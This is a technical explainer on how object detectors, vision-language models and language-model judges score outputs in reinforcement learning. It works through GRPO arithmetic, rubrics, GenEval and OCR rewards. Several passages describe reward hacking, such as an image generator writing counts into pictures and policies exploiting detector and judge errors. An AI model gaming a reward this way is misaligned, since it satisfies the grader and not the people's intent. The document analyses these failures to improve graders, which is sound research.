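# Using object detectors, vision-language models and language-model judges to grade instruction-following in reinforcement learning

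## How a grader's score trains a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In chess, the score is easy to obtain because the rules determine who won. When a model draws pictures or writes answers on request, a person or program has to judge whether the output followed the instruction. Increasingly, the grader is a program. It may be an object detector that counts the apples in a generated image, or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. For written answers, it is often a language model that marks the text against a list of criteria.

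The model being trained is the *policy*, and whatever scores its outputs is the *grader*. Training changes the policy based only on those scores, not on what the instruction's author meant, so the policy learns the grader's mistakes too.

### One training step

Suppose the instruction is "three red apples on a blue plate" and the policy is an image generator. The training program samples several images for that instruction, say four, each from different random noise so that the images differ. The grader gives each image a score, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The program then compares the scores and updates the policy to make images like the high scorers more likely and images like the low scorers less likely. It then moves on to other instructions, using the updated policy to generate the next batch of images.

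The update makes a language model's output more likely by slightly adjusting the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word). A diffusion model, a common type of image generator, starts from noise and removes it over dozens of steps. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treated each step as a choice with its own probability, so the same kind of update could be used to train image generators.

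The score doesn't separate the correct parts of an output from the wrong ones. *ASTERISM* (2026), a paper on models that read several images at once, notes that the standard method applies the same training signal to every token of an answer. Training for image generators usually spreads the final score evenly over all the denoising steps. If an image correctly shows a blue plate but fails because it has the wrong number of apples, the training step makes the plate less likely as well as the apples.

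### The arithmetic of a group

The most common recipe for comparing the scores is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Earlier methods trained a second network to predict how well the policy should do on each prompt. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. Each output gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

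A positive advantage raises the output's probability and a negative one lowers it. The size of the number sets how hard the push is.

Say the first of the four images is right and the other three are wrong. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. The right image gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some code computes the standard deviation with one less than the group size in the denominator, which gives +1.50 and −0.50. The pattern is the same.)

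If the grader wrongly passes the second image, which has four apples, the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. Training then pushes up the probability of the four-apple image as strongly as that of the correct one. With an accurate grader, training would have pushed it down.

| Image | Follows the instruction? | Advantage, accurate grader | Advantage, second image wrongly passed | Advantage, first image wrongly failed |
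|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | +1.73 | +1 | 0 |
| Second | No | −0.58 | +1 | 0 |
| Third | No | −0.58 | −1 | 0 |
| Fourth | No | −0.58 | −1 | 0 |

A grader makes a *false positive* when it passes an output that broke the instruction, and a *false negative* when it fails one that followed it. In the last column of the table, a false negative leaves all four rewards at 0. With no difference between the rewards, the model learns nothing from the one good image. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, defines the false-positive rate as the share of bad outputs that pass and the false-negative rate as the share of good outputs that fail. One minus the sum of these rates is the Youden index, which measures how much of the true signal the grader's scores preserve.

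The scores give no sign that one verdict is wrong, and the error makes the update larger here. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with pass-or-fail rewards, the GRPO update for a prompt scales with the standard deviation of the group's scores. The update is largest when the group splits evenly between passes and fails, and zero when every response gets the same score. The standard deviation is 0.43 for the accurately graded group above and 0.50 for the group with the false positive.

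Unanimous groups are common. Bay and Yearick used the known solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups, and another variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation. Neither change helps when every image for a hard instruction is wrong but the grader passes one. The group should have provided no training signal, but in a group of four, GRPO gives the passed image an advantage of +1.73, the same as a lone correct image would get.

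### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

In *reward hacking*, the measured reward rises while the thing it was meant to measure stays flat or gets worse. This can happen when a grader repeatedly gives the same kind of false positive during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a gap between the true reward that developers want and the proxy that they can compute. The two tend to rise together early in training, but strong optimization then pushes the policy toward unusual outputs, where the proxy is least reliable.

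In an early case, Black and colleagues trained an image generator on prompts that asked for a given number of animals, with a VLM as the grader. The generator began writing the number into the picture. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. This requires no intention by the generator, because images with lettering happened to score higher and each update made lettering more common.

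The usual brake is a *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. With the penalty in place, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence of the policy from the starting model

where β sets the price of moving. For a single output the charge works out at β times the natural logarithm of how many times likelier that output has become. If β is 0.1, an output that is now a hundred times likelier than under the starting model pays about 0.46. The charge falls on useful changes and harmful ones alike, and an output that wrongly earns a full reward of 1 still comes out ahead after paying it.

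The penalty limits some of the damage from a bad grader but cannot fix the grader itself. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator to the same 95% on their target test with and without the penalty. A separate image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it, but only to 4.01 with it. Black and colleagues used no such penalty. They looked through the saved versions of their model and picked the last one before the pictures deteriorated.

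### Where the score comes from

Some graders are plain rules. A few lines of code can count whether an answer uses a word three times, compare a final number with an answer key, or run a program against tests. Rules take little compute and give the same result every time, but they can be wrong. For example, a checker that compares strings will reject "0.5" if the answer key has "1/2", even though they are the same number. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer.

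A *judge* is a language model or VLM that a developer prompts for a verdict. It can check requirements that nobody knows how to write as code, such as whether a summary covers the main objection or whether the dog in a picture looks wet. Because a judge is a learned model, its errors are harder to predict than those of a check written in code.

Preference models instead learn from people's choices between two outputs for the same prompt, and predict which one people will like better. In the standard Bradley-Terry version, the model gives each output a score, and the first score minus the second determines the predicted probability that a person prefers the first output: 50% for a difference of 0, about 73% for 1, and about 88% for 2. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes training on such scores as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are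 hard to quantify. Because the score combines all of an output's qualities into one number, a beautiful picture of four apples may well score higher than a dull picture of three, even if the prompt asked for three.

A *verifier reward* comes from checking an output against stated requirements, with either a rule or a judge, while a *preference reward* comes from a model that predicts which output people would prefer.

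Training on checked outputs is commonly called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that can make the verdict sound indisputable even when a fallible model helps produce it. Liu and colleagues call their counting and colour rewards verifiable and rule-based. The counting rule compares the number of objects found with the number requested, but it relies on an object detector, a neural network that can miss an apple or report one that isn't there.

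In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) call both detectors and VLMs unreliable reward models. They instead check images with Python functions over pixels, with no learned part. This restricts the prompts to circles, squares and triangles in a few colours on a plain background, because nobody has a pixel rule for recognising something like a giraffe.

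A "verifiable" reward can rely on a model that makes many mistakes. *From Handcrafted to Generative* (2026), whose full title describes its icons for Amazon's assistant Alexa+ as "RLVR-Optimized", uses a trained model as its verifier to separate real drawing defects from strokes that are crowded by design. On 769 test cases, the verifier missed 135 of 381 real defects and wrongly flagged 107 of 388 acceptable spots. The paper acknowledges that these errors add noise to the reward.

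Large developers classify tasks in a similar way. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a vision-language model, divides its rewards into verifiable and non-verifiable tasks and counts checking by another model as verifiable. In practice, "verifiable" means that someone wrote down a requirement that can be checked, and it gives little indication of how well the checking works.

### Why machines do the grading

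People can't grade every sample, because there are too many and the scores are needed at once. Black and colleagues generated 256 images per round of training and reached 50,000 in about four hours. At ten seconds an image, one person would need about 139 hours to grade them, so keeping pace would take about 35 people working without a break. People also couldn't grade the images in advance, because each round's images come from a policy that the previous round has just changed. Long written answers would take even longer to grade. People instead do work that can be done once and reused, such as labelling pairs for a preference model or writing the requirements that a grader checks.

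The stated aim of Black and colleagues' 2023 VLM experiments was to replace human labels. LLaVA, an open VLM, described each generated image, and a program scored how closely the description matched the original prompt. Training improved results on some unusual prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The starting model never succeeded at that prompt, so training on it alone would have provided no reward to learn from, but training on many prompts together helped. The images also drifted towards an unrequested cartoon style. The team suspected that this came from the generator's original training data or from LLaVA recognizing simple cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is right, the grader's recognition ability influenced the style the policy learned.

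Reinforcement learning for language models had relied mainly on preference rewards since before ChatGPT. In late 2024, Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, gave RLVR its name and applied it to mathematics and instruction following. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, combined checked rewards with GRPO and made the approach popular. It was attractive because the reward was easy to compute and needed no human annotation, and most people assumed it would be hard to game.

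GRPO reached image generators in mid-2025. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers since then, on video, speech and 3D models as well as still images. They also warn that visual reward models are more prone to hacking.

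## Turning an instruction into checks that can be scored

Many pipelines split the instruction into *atoms*, the smallest parts that a grader can check separately, such as an object, a colour, a count or a relation. A developer could instead ask the grader whether the picture matches the whole prompt, but separate checks show which requirement failed and let training distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. They also require the developer to write a check for every atom and choose a rule for combining the verdicts into the single reward that GRPO needs.

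*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for image generators, gives the example prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". The prompt has seven atoms, and a VLM answers a separate question about each one from the image.

| Atom | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| four | How many bicycles are there? | four |
| white | What colour are the bicycles? | white |
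| bicycles | Are there any bicycles? | yes |
| in front of | Are the bicycles in front of the cows? | yes |
| three | How many cows are there? | three |
| plastic | Are the cows plastic? | yes |
| cows | Are there any cows? | yes |

For a picture from the image generator Flux.1-dev, the VLM gave the expected answer to five of the questions with near certainty, but both counts were wrong.

### Writing the questions

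Kamath and colleagues build their prompts from a template with slots for a count, an attribute, an object and a relation, then another count, attribute and object. They use the same slots to produce the questions, so every atom has a question. The drawback is a small vocabulary of 40 objects, 18 attributes, nine relations and the numbers two to seven. The template can produce "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo", but it has no slot for the camera angle in "musician plays guitar, aerial shot", a prompt from *EvalMuse-40K* by Han, Fan and colleagues.

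For free text, a language model can write the questions. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3 to list the elements of a prompt and write two questions about each. For "a photo of three dogs", the element "three" leads to "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?" A second language model answers every question from the prompt's text alone, and the pipeline drops any question on which the two models disagree. People who checked 1,000 of the remaining questions found only seven unreasonable. The image's score is the share of questions that a VLM answers as expected.

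This filter can only remove bad questions, so any question the language model failed to generate is still missing. Kamath and colleagues describe coverage as a problem for TIFA on prompts with many atoms. If no question checks whether the cows are plastic, a picture with real cows can get full marks, and the reward doesn't push the policy towards plastic ones.

In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) found other faults in TIFA's questions. For a sample of 30 prompts, experts judged 78.5% of the questions atomic and 65.4% unique. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" isn't atomic, because a "no" could mean that the motorcycle is another color or that there is no motorcycle. "Is there a motorcycle?" and "What type of vehicle is this?" aren't unique, because they check the same thing, so the motorcycle counts twice in the average.

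In their alternative, a language model lists the atoms, turns each into a yes-or-no question, and records which questions depend on which others. On the same 30 prompts, 96.5% of the questions were atomic and 97.5% were unique. VLMs often answer that a picture contains no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue. The program uses the dependencies to prevent such contradictions. If the answer to "are there any motorcycles?" is no, it skips the questions about their colour, number and position.

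In training, it matters how the program scores skipped questions. A picture of three plastic cows with no bicycles passes three of the four questions asked, so it scores 0.75 if the program ignores the skipped questions and 3/7, or 0.43, if it counts them as failures. A picture with the wrong number of bicycles, in the wrong colour, in front of the cows scores 5/7, or 0.71. Ignoring the skipped questions would therefore reward the policy for leaving the bicycles out.

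Some phrases don't produce a usable check, however carefully the model splits them. Cho and colleagues found that people disagree about whether a picture is "highly detailed" and can't reliably tell whether it is "8k". Han and colleagues used GPT-4 to split 4,000 prompts and asked their annotators to flag the ones it had split wrongly.

Asking separate questions also multiplies the computation. With 256 images per round of training and seven questions per image, the VLM must answer 1,792 questions each round. Han and colleagues avoid this with a model that scores all the elements of a prompt in one pass.

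### Rubrics for written answers

A *rubric* is the equivalent list of criteria for a written answer. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) describes a judge's yes-or-no decisions on separate criteria as more reliable than ratings of the whole answer on one scale, which it describes as noisy.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li et al., 2025) includes a seven-item rubric, written by an expert, for a request about hikes in the Ozarks. The rubric includes checks that the answer recommends five to eight hikes and lists them from shortest to longest. Another criterion requires trail names in bold, italic and underlined headers. The sample answer used only bold, so it failed this criterion, just as it would have with no formatting at all.

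In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit that three stronger judges all refused. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some, which is a good reason to split compound criteria.

The wording of a criterion also affects which answers earn credit. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) discusses a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. A remark that guidelines differ between regions can earn credit if the criterion is that the answer "considers" the patient's location, but shouldn't if the criterion is that the answer "asks for" it.

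Language models can write rubrics, but these may leave out requirements, as generated questions about images can. He et al. trained a model on thousands of expert rubrics and compared its criteria with those that experts wrote for new prompts. Training raised the model's F1 score from 0.64 to 0.79. A score of 1 would be a perfect match, and both missing and unnecessary criteria lower the score.

Criteria usually differ in importance, so each gets a weight *w*. A positive weight marks something the answer should do and a negative weight marks something it shouldn't. The judge returns *g* = 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and *g* = 0 if not. Mahmoud and colleagues give the reward as

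R = [ Σ(w > 0) w·g + Σ(w < 0) |w|·(1 − g) ] / Σ|w|

where the first sum covers the positive criteria, the second covers the negative ones, and the division keeps the reward between 0 and 1. (All the weights in their own experiments were positive.)

Suppose a rubric for the stent question gives +5 for asking where the patient lives, +3 for stating how often to have checkups, and −2 for telling the patient to stop taking medication. An answer that only states a frequency gets (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. A blank answer gets 0.2 for not giving the bad advice. This credit does no harm under GRPO, because the score is the weighted sum of the verdicts plus a constant, all divided by the total weight. Every answer to the prompt receives the same constant, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

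Other schemes treat some criteria differently. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) separates criteria into requirements, bonuses and penalties. Bonuses add reward when met, but missing one does not count as a fault. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), answers earn weighted partial credit, but a confirmed "pitfall" cancels it. This veto suits faults that nothing else in the answer can make up for, such as dangerous medical advice.

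### Combining the scores

For images, the usual ways to combine check scores are the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and an all-must-pass rule. The geometric mean of seven scores is the seventh root of their product. The all-must-pass rule gives 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise, which is the same as multiplying yes-or-no verdicts scored as 1 or 0. A VLM can also score each atom from 0 to 1, based on the probability it gives to the expected answer. Multiplying these scores gives a softer version of the all-must-pass rule.

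| Scores for the seven atoms | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Six at 0.95, one at 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| All at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| The Flux.1-dev picture: five at 0.99, both counts near 0 | 0.71 | 0.01 | about 0 |

In the second row, raising the weak atom from 0.10 to 0.20 adds 0.014 to the arithmetic mean, but adds about 0.07 to both the geometric mean and the product, which doubles the product. For a given prompt, the geometric mean and the product rank images in the same order, but the product shrinks as prompts get longer, even when every atom scores well.

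With yes-or-no verdicts, the geometric mean gives no partial credit, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. With soft scores, it can magnify trivial differences. The VLM gave a probability of about 8 in 100 million to "four" for the Flux.1-dev picture. If that rose to 8 in a million, the picture would still be just as wrong, but its geometric mean would nearly double, from about 0.009 to 0.017. GRPO divides by the spread of the group's scores, so in a group of equally bad pictures it could turn this difference into a full-sized update. Setting a minimum value for each atom's score would prevent this.

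### When every sample fails

Suppose the policy generates four images for the bicycle prompt, all with the wrong number of bicycles. The images satisfy four, five, five and six of the seven atoms. Under all-must-pass, all four score 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Under the arithmetic mean, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so training reinforces the image with six atoms right.

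Hard prompts make such groups common. In Kamath and colleagues' human evaluation, the best generator got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. On seven-atom prompts without rewriting, Flux.1-dev got everything right 4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 18%. At those rates, about 85% of Flux.1-dev's groups of four and 45% of Gemini's would contain no success, even with a perfect grader. The shares would be higher still because some prompts are surely harder than others.

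### When an average hides a failure

With the arithmetic mean, training can continue, but the policy doesn't necessarily learn the missing skill. None of the four images above has the right number of bicycles, so the counting check lowers all their scores equally and has no effect on the update. The policy improves on the other atoms instead.

An average can also favour a policy that usually fails the hardest requirement. Suppose the table's scores are the rates at which two policies satisfy each atom, and the atoms succeed or fail independently. The policy that satisfies six atoms 95% of the time and counting 10% of the time has an average reward of 0.83, while the policy that satisfies every atom 80% of the time averages 0.80. Yet the first satisfies all seven atoms in about 7% of images and the second in about 21%. If better counting made colours and objects slightly worse, the arithmetic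 mean would discourage it.

Giving the hard atom more weight can fix this. In the example, the second policy scores higher once counting has only about 1.3 times the weight of each other atom. During training, Fan and Yoon raise the weights of the kinds of criteria the policy misses most, within limits that stop optional criteria from outweighing essential ones. Another option is to mix rules, as *PRISM* (2026) does when training a model to rewrite prompts for an image generator. It combines an overall score with one that depends on the worst single shortfall.

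In experiments on written answers, all-must-pass rewards have mostly worked better. He et al. trained Meta's language model Llama 4 Maverick with each rule and measured how often its answers met every criterion. The average over three categories rose from 51.4% to 58.1% with all-must-pass rewards, but only to 53.6% when the reward was the fraction of criteria met. The test also used the all-must-pass standard, which gave that reward an advantage. The fractional reward raised the score on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation from 51.0% to 64.4%, compared with 56.4% for all-must-pass, but lowered the score on complex single requests from 60.7% to 49.8%.

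*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) compared all-must-pass scoring with averaging on three smaller language models. All-must-pass did better on all four tests for Qwen2.5-7B, and the results for Qwen3-4B were mixed. With Llama3.2-3B, training on the average became unstable, and the share of prompts in IFEval, a standard test, on which the model followed every instruction fell from 70.6% to 68.2%. All-must-pass raised that share to 76.2%. The paper attributes the instability to the ambiguity of averages, since two answers that meet different requirements can get the same score. That is plausible, but one unstable run is weak evidence for it.

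These language models could already satisfy every requirement fairly often, so the all-must-pass rule gave them successes to learn from. An image generator that succeeds on 4% of seven-atom prompts would have far fewer. Giving it partial credit early in training and applying a stricter rule later seems sensible, though neither paper tested that schedule.

*Rubrics to Tokens* also applied the verdicts to particular words. A second network predicts which tokens matter for each requirement, so if an answer contains the forbidden word "ride", the penalty falls mainly on that word and its neighbours. Adding this token-level signal to the ordinary reward raised the share of prompts with every requirement met by an average of 2.5 percentage points over the strongest results without it, and increased computing time by 8.5%.

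## Grading images with object detectors and text readers

A developer can check objects, counts, colours and positions with an object detector instead of asking a VLM. The detector takes an image and returns a list of objects, each with a class name, a box around it and a confidence from 0 to 1. A short program then counts the boxes or compares their coordinates. An optical character recognition (OCR) model reads any text in the image, and the program compares it with the words requested in the prompt.

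*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a benchmark for image generators built around an object detector, and other teams later used its grader as a training reward. Its 553 prompts, such as "a photo of a red bicycle", come from templates and cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colours, position, and attribute binding (giving two objects different colours). The objects come from the 80 classes of COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the counts range from two to four.

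### How GenEval grades an image

The detector is Mask2Former, trained on COCO. It gives each object a box and a mask, which marks the object's pixels. The program keeps every object with a confidence above 0.3 and checks that the requested classes are there. The one-object and two-object tasks need no further checks.

Counting needs a stricter confidence threshold because the detector tends to return too many low-confidence boxes when an image contains several objects of the same kind. Ghosh and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9 for counting, and agreement with human annotators rose from 0.37 to 0.65, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement).

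To find an object's colour, the program crops the image to the object's box and uses the mask to paint everything else grey. It passes the result to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP compares the crop with a phrase such as "a photo of a red bicycle" for each of ten colours, and the program chooses the colour whose phrase matches best. The cropping and painting matter most when the picture has two coloured objects, and they raised kappa for attribute binding from 0.01 to 0.49.

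Position comes from the boxes alone. If *y* is the distance from the top of the image to the centre of a box and *h* is the height of the box, object B is below object A when

y(B) > y(A) + 0.1 × [h(A) + h(B)]

The rules for above, left and right have the same form, except that left and right use widths instead of heights. The added term is there because people don't call one object "below" another when the two are almost level or merge into each other. Ghosh and colleagues chose 0.1 because it best matched people's answers.

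An image scores 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. On 1,200 images, these scores agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. That was good agreement for images from 2023 generators, but Kamath and colleagues found that it has since become much worse.

### How one stage's error reaches the next

Each stage works on the previous stage's output, and later stages can't correct a mistake. If the detector misses an object, the program never checks its colour or position. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, the detector labelled a dining table drawn by Bagel, a 2025 image generator, as a bench with a confidence of 0.86. The program then reported that the picture had no dining table. Unlike this table, tables in COCO photographs usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them.

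Objects with holes cause a different problem. The mask often covers the holes as well as the object, so the background inside them isn't painted grey. If a red bicycle is in front of a hedge, the crop passed to CLIP has a lot of green between the spokes, and CLIP may well classify the bicycle as the wrong colour. The correct picture then fails, even though the detector found the bicycle and CLIP's answer matched the pixels it received.

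Small error rates add up in such a chain. Suppose the detector finds each object 95% of the time and CLIP names each colour correctly 90% of the time. For a correct picture of two coloured objects, all four steps succeed only about 73% of the time if the errors are independent.

The position rule can fail a correct picture even when both boxes are perfect. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a "suitcase under a table", where the boxes overlap so much that a correct picture would probably fail. If the table's box is 300 pixels high and a suitcase 240 pixels high stands under it on the same floor line, the suitcase's centre is 30 pixels lower than the table's, but the rule requires more than 54. A suitcase 100 pixels high passes, since its centre is 100 pixels lower and the rule requires more than 40. In this arrangement, the suitcase passes only if it is less than two-thirds as high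 as the table. This makes GenEval somewhat less accurate as a benchmark, but using the same rule as a reward would push the policy towards small suitcases.

The program is designed to ignore extra objects outside the counting task, so it accepts some wrong pictures, such as one of three books and two laptops for the prompt "a photo of a book and a laptop". It also can't check anything that has no COCO class. Ghosh and colleagues point out that it can count people but not their fingers. Newer detectors such as Grounding DINO, which some projects now use for rewards, accept object names as free text, so they aren't limited to COCO's 80 classes.

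### Turning the detector's output into a reward

In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available image generator, on GenEval's grader. They tested the model with the strict pass-or-fail score but trained it on a more graded reward. For counting, the reward is

r = 1 − |N(found) − N(asked)| / N(asked)

For position and colour, an image earns part of the reward if it has the right number of objects, and the rest if their position or colour is also right.

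If the prompt is "a photo of three apples" and the four images in a group show four, four, five and six apples, the strict rule scores them all 0 and the policy learns nothing. The graded reward ranks the images by how close their counts are to three, so training moves the policy towards fewer apples. The last two columns of the table show what happens if two apples overlap in the first image and the detector puts a single box around both, a known weakness of the detector.

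| Apples in the image | Reward | Advantage | Reward, two apples merged in the first image | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.67 | +0.90 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| Four | 0.67 | +0.90 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| Five | 0.33 | −0.30 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| Six | 0 | −1.51 | 0 | −1.34 |

The first two images are equally wrong, but the merged box gives one of them three times the advantage of the other. If the detector often merges overlapping apples, training will make overlapping apples more common.

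Liu and colleagues generated their training prompts with GenEval's scripts and removed any that matched a test prompt, including those that differed only in the order of two objects. They used the most prompts for the tasks where the starting model was weakest, with seven position prompts and five counting prompts for every prompt about a single object's colour.

### Adding randomness to the generator

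GRPO also needs a probability for each step that the generator takes, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 doesn't supply one. It is a flow-matching model, which starts from random noise and moves it towards an image by following a velocity that the network predicts. Once the starting noise is fixed, so is the whole path. In symbols, with *x* for the partly formed image, *v* for the velocity and *t* for time, which runs from 1 (noise) to 0 (image), the model follows

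dx = v dt

Liu and colleagues replaced this with

dx = [v + (σ² / 2t)(x + (1 − t)v)] dt + σ dw

where dw is fresh random noise and σ sets its size. The extra term inside the square brackets compensates for the noise, so that the images as a whole keep the same distribution at every point along the way. Each step is now a draw from a bell curve with a known centre and width, and the program can compute how likely it was. To save time, they sampled with 10 steps during training and 40 in testing.

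### What Flow-GRPO achieved

The GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%. The scores for each task, which *STAR* (Shen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists beside its own, show where the gain came from.

| GenEval task | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
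| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The position score improved most, from the lowest of any task to nearly the highest. Position is also the task that the grader decides by arithmetic on the bounding boxes, and a model can pass that check most reliably by drawing the two objects well apart.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the skills carried over to things the policy hadn't trained on. When they trained it on 60 object classes and tested it on the other 20, the score on those 20 rose from 0.64 to 0.90. A policy trained on counts of two to four drew five or six objects correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. So the training taught more than a set of memorised pictures, although counting carried over much less well than the other skills. The 20 new classes were still COCO classes, because the detector couldn't have graded any others.

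The GenEval-trained model was also tested on T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with its own prompts and graders. Its score for relative position (left, right, above and below) nearly doubled, from 0.29 to 0.54. Counting rose from 0.59 to 0.68 and colour from 0.80 to 0.84, while texture, which the training never rewarded, slipped from 0.73 to 0.72. Because a different detector produced the position and counting scores, those gains are better evidence of real improvement than the 95% on GenEval. They are smaller than the GenEval gain, but the two benchmarks use different scales and prompts, so the gap doesn't measure how much of that gain was specific to GenEval's grader.

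### The same reward with and without a KL penalty

GenEval's grader doesn't measure sharpness, lighting or texture, so these don't affect the score as long as the detector can find the objects. Liu and colleagues measured those qualities separately, on a set of general prompts, with DeQA, a model that rates image quality from 1 to 5. The DeQA score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without a KL penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. GenEval accuracy was 95% in both cases. The penalty made a smaller difference to image quality in text rendering, where the DeQA score was 3.66 without it and 4.06 with it. Text accuracy was 93% without the penalty and 92% with it.

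For a flow-matching model, the penalty at each step is proportional to the squared difference between the velocities predicted by the policy and the starting model. Many policies could score 0.95 on GenEval, including some that produce ugly images, because the reward is the same either way. The penalty is smallest for the policies closest to the starting model, which already produced good images.

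Liu and colleagues say that adding the penalty differs in practice from stopping an unpenalised run early. Stopping early protects image quality but gives up the reward that further training would bring. Their penalised run took longer, but it reached the same reward as the unpenalised run with image quality almost intact. This was possible because a picture can both look good and have the right number of apples.

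### Reading text in images

For text rendering, the prompt puts the wanted words in quotation marks and an OCR model reads the image. The reward depends on the edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other:

r = max(1 − N(edits) / N(characters asked), 0)

If the prompt asks for "BAKERY" and the sign reads "BAKRY", inserting one letter corrects it, so the reward is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. In Liu and colleagues' tests, training on this reward raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's text accuracy from 59% to 92%. As with GenEval, the same score was used for both training and testing.

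Details of the code can change what the formula rewards. In verl-omni, an open library for training image generators, *genrm_ocr* ignores spaces and capitalization, and sets the edit distance to zero if the requested string appears anywhere in the text the reader returns. If the prompt asks for "BAKERY", a sign with that word above two lines of gibberish gets full marks. The reward in *VAR RL Done Right* (2026) adds a similarity score to a completeness score that takes the reader's confidence into account, then subtracts a penalty.

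A deeper problem is that developers train OCR models to recover words from poor images, so a good model can read a word correctly even when a letter is missing a stroke. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that OCR models turn malformed letters into the words they were probably meant to form, and skip smudged text altogether. Both errors reduce the edit distance and inflate the reward.

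Zhu and colleagues tested how well models could flag the malformed characters that annotators had marked in generated English text. The OCR model PP-OCRv5 got an F1 score of 0.000 and GPT-5 got 0.170. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM, got 0.032, but reached 0.862 after they trained it on 1.4 million labelled examples, many of them synthetic. The other models scored low partly because they weren't built for this task. People still use such models for it. For example, verl-omni's *FlowGRPO Trainer*, a guide updated in July 2026, uses Qwen3-VL-8B without that extra training as the text reader for its reward.

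Zhu and colleagues' reward gives equal weight to matching the words and to forming the letters properly. The letter score is 1 minus five times the share of malformed characters, with a floor of 0, so one malformed character in twenty lowers it to 0.75. They compared this reward with the ordinary OCR reward by training the generator Flux.1-dev on each.

| Flux.1-dev, English text | Well-formed letters | Matching words |
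|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.672 | 0.336 |
| Ordinary OCR reward | 0.976 | 0.602 |
| TextPecker reward | 0.988 | 0.719 |

The ordinary OCR reward fixed most of the malformed letters even though its text reader couldn't detect them. Presumably a badly drawn letter often causes a misreading, which lowers the reward, and only subtler faults get through. The TextPecker reward has a clearer advantage in matching the words, but TextPecker also measured the match, which favours the policy trained on it. On one benchmark, however, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored lower on TextPecker's word measure after training on the TextPecker reward (0.593) than after training on the OCR reward (0.671), while the benchmark's own accuracy measure ranked the two in the opposite order.

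### What a higher GenEval score can show

Flow-GRPO's 95% has the same weakness, because the same pipeline computed both the training reward and the test score. Testing on new prompts guards against memorisation but not against the grader's mistakes. For example, a detector that counts overlapping apples as one can pass a picture with too many apples in both training and testing.

Because the grader wrongly fails some correct pictures (false negatives), even a perfect generator should score below 100%. Kamath and colleagues found that the grader scored one recent generator 17.7 points below human judgments. A policy that scores 95% or more has probably learned both to follow the prompt and to draw pictures that this detector can read, with separate objects seen from familiar angles. Nothing is wrong with such pictures, but the score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each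 kind of learning.

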